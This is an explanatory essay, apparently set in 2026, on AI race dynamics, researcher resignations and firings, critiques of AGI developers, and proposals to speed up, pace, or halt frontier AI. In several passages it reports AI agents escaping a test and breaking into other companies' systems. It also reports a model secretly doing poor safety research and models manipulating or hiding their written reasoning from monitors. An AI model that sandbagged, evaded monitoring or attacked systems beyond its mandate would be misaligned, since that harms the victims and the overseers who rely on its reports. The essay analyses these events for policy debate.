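- If both hurry, each is equally likely to win, and the pressure lowers either winner's chance of success by 10 points. Each company therefore expects the average of 70% and 40%, which is 55%.

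| | B goes slowly | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A sees 90%, B sees 90% | A sees 50%, B sees 80% |
| **A hurries** | A sees 80%, B sees 50% | A sees 55%, B sees 55% |

If A expects B to hurry, A should hurry too, because 55% is better than 50%. B reasons the same way about A. Both may end up with 55% when they could have had 90%, even though neither is greedy or indifferent to the danger.

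Companies like these could still avoid the race. A does better by going slowly whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will do the same. Each might only need to let inspectors confirm that it has slowed down.

The desire to be first makes the problem harder. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal response to Coxon that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of "less responsible" competitors. Suppose each company also values being first as much as 30 percentage points of safety, and has an even chance of being first when both choose the same speed. If B goes slowly, A now scores 110 by hurrying and 105 by going slowly. If B hurries, A scores 70 by hurrying and 50 by going slowly. The same is true for B, so both companies will hurry whatever they expect the other to do, and each will score 70 instead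 of the 105 they would each get by both going slowly. They would now slow down only if something changed the payoffs, such as a law with heavy penalties. Reassurance about the other's plans would no longer be enough.

In the table, the case for racing also depends heavily on each company's opinion of itself. A thinks it is 30 points safer than B, B thinks it is 30 points safer than A, and they can't both be right. Suppose they are equally careful, so that either has a 65% chance of success if it hurries alone and 55% if both hurry. A company that cares only about safety should then go slowly even if its rival hurries, because joining in would just make the rival rush. With these numbers, racing makes sense only if a company is more than 20 points safer than its rival, and the people who judge that usually work for the company.

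### Researchers who left

Many safety researchers at OpenAI came to doubt that it was the careful company. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align superintelligence. According to the technology news site TNW, the company dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI. The company disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

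Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready to handle it. He said that staff who tried to publish research about the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what they could publish. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter (printed in full by VentureBeat) asking companies to let staff criticise them and report risks without retaliation.

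A company can close a team without abandoning its work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. That arrangement could work well, but we can't tell from reporting lines whether anyone listens to these people.

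David Robinson's criticism is harder to answer by reorganising. He had written the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before he resigned in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes an essay in which he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that failures become more serious as the technology improves. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also reports his complaint that hurrying from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

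People who resign are a biased sample, since contented employees rarely publish essays about why they are staying. The response to Coxon from employees who stayed is therefore unusually informative. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported much of what he said and kept their jobs. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

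Several of those who left OpenAI had lost faith in the company but still thought that careful people should build AGI. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on alignment, and Sutskever set up his own laboratory. Coxon had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but his resignation damages the builders' case more because he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

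Researchers who stay can reply that if they resigned, someone less worried would take the job. The companies make the same argument about themselves, and it has a similar weakness. A worried researcher may make the models safer, but their skill and good reputation also help the company compete.

### The October dismissals

News emerged at the start of October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports each person's account of what happened.

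Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not.

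Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says he believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

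OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't disclosed the details.

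Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to protect confidential information, since a leak could help a rival or a hacker, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as martyrs for safety. But a company has to describe the offence specifically if it wants the public to believe its account of a dismissal over safety work.

Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they could also discourage remaining staff. The three say in their letter that employees have become afraid to speak, and they worry that OpenAI will use the affair to justify giving outside auditors less access. They deny telling The Information, a technology publication, about concerns that Astra was difficult to monitor. Those concerns were already public before the dismissals. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) discuss them in *AISN #81*, an issue of their newsletter for the Center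 for AI Safety.

This matters because the builders' case relies on people inside the companies noticing danger and saying so. Amodei's race to the top also depends on outsiders being able to see which company behaves best. If staff are afraid to talk to an auditor, a careless company can look much like a careful one.

### Does the promise of utopia distort judgement?

Some critics think the builders' reasoning goes wrong earlier, because the prize is so attractive. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest version of this charge in 2024. They called the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI the TESCREAL bundle, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

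Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a dream of transcending human limits that goes back to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the promise of utopia lets AI companies present themselves as humanity's benefactors while they exploit low-paid data labellers, take other people's writing and art, and build systems that discriminate. They think fear of extinction can serve the same purpose, since it makes a few companies look like the only ones who can save the world.

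They also argue that engineers can test a bridge because everyone knows what it is for, whereas AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can list the conditions under which it has to be safe. They would rather have systems with a defined purpose that people can test, which is close to Suleyman's preference for specialised AI.

The engineering argument is good and doesn't depend on the historical one, which is weaker. Some early transhumanists were eugenicists, including the biologist Julian Huxley, but wanting to cure ageing isn't wrong just because a eugenicist once wanted it too. The label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, for example, belongs to several of the movements on the list but wants nobody to build AGI now.

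Gebru and Torres are right that a large enough future can make any present harm look trivial, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. But Bostrom used his enormous estimates of the future's size to argue for caution, so that size can't by itself explain why someone hurries to build AGI. They also have to believe that success is likely, or that they are the right person to attempt it.

This second belief worries Häggström. He thinks Amodei is driven less by money than by glory and ambition. As evidence he quotes the last paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes that humanity tends to find the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute", and that "we have no time to lose". Häggström thinks Amodei imagines himself as a superhero leading humanity along a narrow path to a glorious future, and might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone's permission. He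 adds that high intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning, finding arguments for what they already want to do.

The quotation is weak evidence for all this, because Amodei credits humanity, not himself, with courage and nobility in that paragraph. But Häggström's general worry still holds, because someone who has spent years building AGI would find it very painful to conclude that he shouldn't have.

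Dave Karpf, who has analysed the manifestos of technology executives for years, accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think his sincerity matters much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Nolan reported that the sale might value Anthropic at close to $2 trillion. At that price, an employee who owned a hundred-thousandth of the company would have about $20 million, a sum that could sway anyone.

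Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry police itself. In September, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors inside some banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the company's engineers, they would soon apply for jobs there, and if the company's investors paid them just as well, they would hardly be independent. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts.

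Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position. In his November essay, he calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Karpf could still object that a company is helping to write its own rules, since he thinks Amodei has only ever wanted regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage.

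Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential and the assurance that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. He says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that careless developers could make the risks much worse, but it doesn't follow that careful ones could make the risks small. He thinks Amodei "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy would otherwise make no sense.

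This is the most damaging of the criticisms, because it concerns a gap in the argument rather than anyone's character. Amodei's rejection of the idea that the outcome is a roll of cosmic dice shows that people can change the risk. He needs the much stronger claim that they can make it very small. They might reduce a 40% risk to 25%, which would still be large. The head of alignment science at his own company says the company isn't clearly on track to have a plan for superintelligence.

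### What the builders can say in reply

Amodei worried about grand talk before his critics accused him of it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist. He also disliked hearing AI leaders talk as though they were prophets with a personal mission to bring about the new world, and thought it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. He may still give in to the temptation Häggström describes, but he has at least thought about it.

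He also thought it was more useful to talk about the risks because they depended on what people did, whereas market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway. But if the benefits will come anyway, they aren't a reason for Anthropic in particular to build AGI. Anthropic then has to justify its existence by how much safer it makes the outcome, which brings back the question of how much it speeds up everyone else.

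His medical motive makes the charge of vanity less plausible, since many people who have watched a relative suffer from a disease want to cure it. But it doesn't make his judgement more reliable, because someone with a sick relative has good reason to want a treatment soon and may therefore underestimate its dangers.

Hope may also be useful in itself. Amodei wrote that fear isn't enough to motivate people, and that they also need something to fight for. Rudolf and Florence point to the myth of Oedipus, whose father tried to have him killed to escape a prophecy, and so ensured that Oedipus wouldn't recognise him when they met. They fear that people who think only about catastrophe could similarly bring it about. With AI this could happen unusually directly, because models learn how AIs behave from what people write about them. Anthropic's finding that stories about well-behaved AIs improved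 its models gives this idea some support. However, this is a reason to describe a good future, which people can do without building AGI.

The most general reply is that people's motives don't determine whether their arguments are sound. Anyone can check the reasoning in a payoff table without knowing who drew it up. Amodei could be vain and still be right that careful training lowers the risk. His critics have motives too, since alarming predictions attract readers and donations.

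Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Few people can judge whether Anthropic's unpublished methods are good enough, or whether it is 20 points safer than its rivals. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon earns a large fee for each operation would be wise to get a second opinion from a doctor who earns the same either way, even if the surgeon seems honest.

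## Should AGI be built faster, more slowly or not at all?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky all think AI could do enormous good. Andreessen wants companies to build it faster, Amodei wants them to slow down, and Yudkowsky wants them to stop. They disagree less about the potential benefits than about how safe AGI would be if developers built it now, how much safer extra time would make it, and whether anyone could persuade rivals to wait.

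### The case for speed

Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. 404 Media quotes him as claiming that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". According to Fortune (2023), he also argues that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look after individuals.

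DT Next's *The Automation Race* reports that Andreessen named two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism among his "patron saints". The two founders had wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists other supporters, including Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, and describes AI safety as one of the movement's chief adversaries.

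Andreessen is right that delay can have victims. If aligned AGI would immediately prevent every death, each year without it would cost 62 million lives, or about 0.75% of the world's population. But a misaligned AGI might kill everyone. Counting only lives, a year's delay saves more people than it costs if it lowers the chance of that by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. (Bostrom's timing models set a higher bar, up to about 2.5 points, because they give everyone a one-in-forty chance of dying each year.)

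The argument for speed therefore holds only if the risk is already tiny or extra time would hardly reduce it. Cures would also have to reach patients quickly. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions determine the pace, most of the 62 million would still die that year.

Accelerationism has lost some of its best-known advocates. The online movement had largely faded by 2026, although Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) that January. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, but in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, he said that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

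David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's science and technology council, is now the most influential opponent of a slowdown. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Even if that were true, it would be weak evidence about the danger, because senior colleagues who stayed shared much of Coxon's worry.

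Sacks has a better objection to the law that Amodei proposed in November. He calls the law "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models. The many businesses that adapt small models for their own use can't absorb those costs. A company that spends billions on training could easily afford a $5 million audit, but the same audit would bankrupt a startup that builds software for dentists.

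A law could avoid this by covering only the most powerful models, and Amodei's proposals are about frontier models and the companies that build them. One proposal is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next. This would slow the leading company most, so a leading company would be unlikely to propose it only to protect its position. But exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and those models will improve.

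### The case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and it had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as a plea for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", so a person could sign without wanting a slowdown yet. According to the statement, its signatories turned to a government because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing the tools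 without waiting for the US government.

Some legislators want the same. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework and to keep working together until progress on safety overtook progress on capability.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards.

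His reasons are technical. Developers have two main ways to train a model to behave well, and he thinks both are fragile:

- They can reward good conduct while the model learns to achieve goals. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face respected a rule against manipulating people, yet ignored the spirit of other values they had learned.
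- They can draw on the well-behaved characters in the text the model first learned from. But if developers then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they justify whatever works.

OpenAI's main check on the results is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

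OpenAI's experience that autumn supports him. In the same essay, he called GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the company reported that Astra had secretly done poor work on some safety research, while Sol had not. Astra may still be better behaved overall, but a developer that relies on monitoring should have found the problem sooner.

Pachocki also says that the best argument he knows for speed is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure them. Unlike Andreessen's argument, this one should appeal to people who think AI is very dangerous. It gives companies a strong reason to let defenders use the best existing models early, but a weaker reason to train much stronger ones quickly, because rivals and criminals will eventually have similar models and defenders will then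 face worse attacks. Pachocki says defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### What Amodei would do with the time

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei acknowledges that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Two developments persuaded him. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him, because a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

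Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't deceive people or act independently to any serious extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in relevant ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before AI reached critical levels.

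This is a good answer to people who say that delay only postpones the problem. But it also supports stopping altogether, since researchers could study today's models for years without anyone training stronger ones. To favour slow progress over none, Amodei needs to add that some problems appear only in stronger models. Pachocki agrees, saying that progress in alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. His example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once models could reason in writing.

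Amodei's September plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that others could verify what the companies were doing. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China, while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

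In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations with a government licence, would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
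5. The government would pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period directly delays recursive self-improvement. If a company finished training a model on 1 January, under the fourth rule the model could write software for customers from the first day, but it couldn't help design its successor until March or April. People would have that time to study it first.

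### What companies have done so far

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this plan voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

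Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the six-week delay with a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company could make up most of the lost time.

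Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals are close behind, but it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

Waiting periods cause longer delays in the same model. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, AI able to match the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, but even the longest delay is well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

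The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and the US government has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But no new law had followed by the start of December, as VandeHei and Allen noted at the time. They also report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. If they are right, AI development would still need to be paced after researchers had solved alignment.

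### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban because they believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for such a ban, because society already takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry.

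Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI with Soares and Yudkowsky, drafted a treaty to show how a ban could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how many arithmetic operations (FLOPs) anyone could use to train an AI.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty forbids training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they can do as they like.

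The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train its equal in the same way again. People could keep using existing AI, provided it was safe.

Inspectors could enforce the limits because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

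Limiting chips isn't enough, because better algorithms get more out of each one. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a permitted training run ten years from now could achieve what takes a thousand times as much computation today. The treaty therefore also bans some research. This is its most troubling part, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect banned research. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers here as well.

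Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would give up useful AI, America would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the system of control could help authoritarian governments. The halt might last for decades, and nearly every country would have to take part. They estimate that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only America and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

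They thought in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. The treaty aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. According to Amodei, that automation has already begun, so governments may have to stop it while it is under way.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a long slowdown instead of a complete halt. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a world that follows this "Plan A" and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Team member Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

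Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal between America and China. Because they don't trust each other, the deal has to survive attempts to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the old ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The plan's team estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. The countries would then raise the ceiling on their AIs' abilities at the same time and by the same amount.

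In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Because they don't assume it is aligned, they keep it in data centres with connections so slow that copying its weights out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment for several years. People allow anything smarter only when they are very sure of the results.

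Alexander gives four reasons not to go even more slowly. Treaties collapse, one side's hidden chips could eventually produce a dangerous AI, and better technology will make secret projects easier. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases, which aligned AI might prevent. He concludes that a delay of decades could be too long.

His examples of failed treaties don't settle the matter. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and a treaty that short-lived would ruin Plan A too. The START agreements on nuclear weapons and their successor treaty lasted for decades, long enough for a twenty-year halt. The choice between Plan A and a halt depends more on whether genius-level AI would help researchers solve alignment or would mainly be another danger. Pachocki's remark about progress in safety favours Plan A, while Astra's poor work on safety research favours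 a halt.

Plan A's slowdown would also include most of what accelerationists want. In the story, genius-level AI can take most white-collar jobs, and the economy more than doubles in some years. Every American receives a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 in 2033, which rises to $1.6 million by 2035. Alexander writes that if Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A would deliver it by 2035. He expects faster progress under the slowdown than any accelerationist now predicts without one.

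If these forecasts are even roughly right, a long slowdown would harm people alive today much less than Andreessen fears, because most cures would already be available and they would be waiting only for superintelligence. Alexander acknowledges that the plan is unnecessary if AI turns out to be much less powerful.

The politics are the least convincing part of *AI 2040*, which assumes that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. One reader objected that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies too. That would make the deal easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate power in one government, when Plan A tries to spread it.

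For now, Lifland advises America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refuses whatever America offers, he thinks America should resume research as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

### How much does a year buy?

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants one immediately. They agree about most of the dangers but differ over how quickly research reduces them. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, whereas Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help.

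Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if developers launch AGI now, and research reduces that chance by the same proportion every year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 10 years | Time until the risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | less than 0.1% | 4 years |
| 10% | 32% | 14% | 28 years |
| 1% | 39% | 36% | 298 years |

In the first row, Amodei's extra year or two removes most of the danger, and Plan A's decade is longer than necessary. In the second, the chance of disaster would be nearly one in three under his plan and still one in seven under Plan A. In the last row, no slowdown that people alive today could live through would make AGI safe, so the choice is between accepting the risk and giving up AGI until somebody finds a completely different approach.

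Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In 2026, researchers found better ways to train models, but some of their ways of checking them got worse. The rate also depends on how many people work on safety. A slowdown would achieve more if companies moved half their researchers to safety than if everybody waited.

The time needed to make AGI safe also determines how many rivals have to cooperate. If a year is enough, American companies could perhaps take that year and still stay ahead of China, as Amodei hopes. If it takes ten years, America can't take that time alone and stay ahead, because its lead is much shorter than that.

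### Tools instead of AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks people can get the benefits of AGI without building it, which would give them much less reason to accept any of these risks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be extremely useful and still leave people in charge. For instance, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist is highly intelligent but not autonomous.

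Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human ability, and to encourage tools instead. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips. They would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of limited, controllable tools would be exempt, which would give companies a financial reason to choose tools. He leaves open building something more powerful later, if people understand it and decide on it together.

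The case for using specialised AI instead of AGI looks strongest in medicine. Researchers could use specialised AI to find drugs and design trials, and patients would have to wait for those trials even if AGI had found the drug. If trials and hospitals are the main bottleneck, AGI might cure diseases only a little sooner than specialised AI would.

Tools that need people to direct them are less likely to bring full abundance, because in Jones and Tonetti's model the largest economic gains came from automating the last tasks that still needed people. A society with such tools could become much richer without ending scarcity, and it would probably take much longer to reach other stars.

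The line between a tool and an AGI is also hard to maintain. A company that sells a clever general assistant can make it more profitable by letting it work alone for longer, and each small step looks harmless. In March 2025, Aguirre described autonomy as the ability that lagged behind. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were autonomous enough to escape from a test and break into other companies' systems. Governments would now have to take autonomy away from products people already use, which is harder than forbidding something nobody has built yet.

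### Where the policies part

Changing one belief can change which policy a person supports without affecting their hopes for AGI. An accelerationist who came to think the risk was 20%, and that a year's work would halve it, should want to wait. Someone who favours Amodei's plan but learns that alignment will take decades would have to choose between a treaty and the risk of building AGI before alignment is solved. A supporter of the treaty who became certain that China would never sign might reluctantly prefer a careful American developer to a careless one elsewhere.

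Most of these writers don't say how much weight they give to people who don't exist yet, so the last column of the table shows how much weight each policy requires.

| Policy | Odds that AGI built now would be aligned | How much safety a year buys | Would rivals slow down too? | Must future people count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go faster | Very good | Too little to justify the deaths | Doesn't matter if AGI is already safe | No. Counting them would favour caution unless the risk was almost zero |
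| Pace development | Not good enough to keep going at full speed | A great deal | American companies would if the law made them; China might | No, if a year or two is enough |
| Plan A | Poor | A moderate amount, so many years are necessary | Yes, if America and China can inspect each other's chips | Not necessarily, since most cures arrive during the delay |
| Halt | Very poor | Little, so the halt may last decades | Only under a global treaty with inspections | Mostly yes, because many people alive today would die waiting |
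| Build tools instead | Very poor, since people may be unable to control AGI at all | Less important, because people can have most of the benefits without AGI | Yes, if governments enforce limits through the few chip makers | No, if tools can deliver most of the medicine and wealth |
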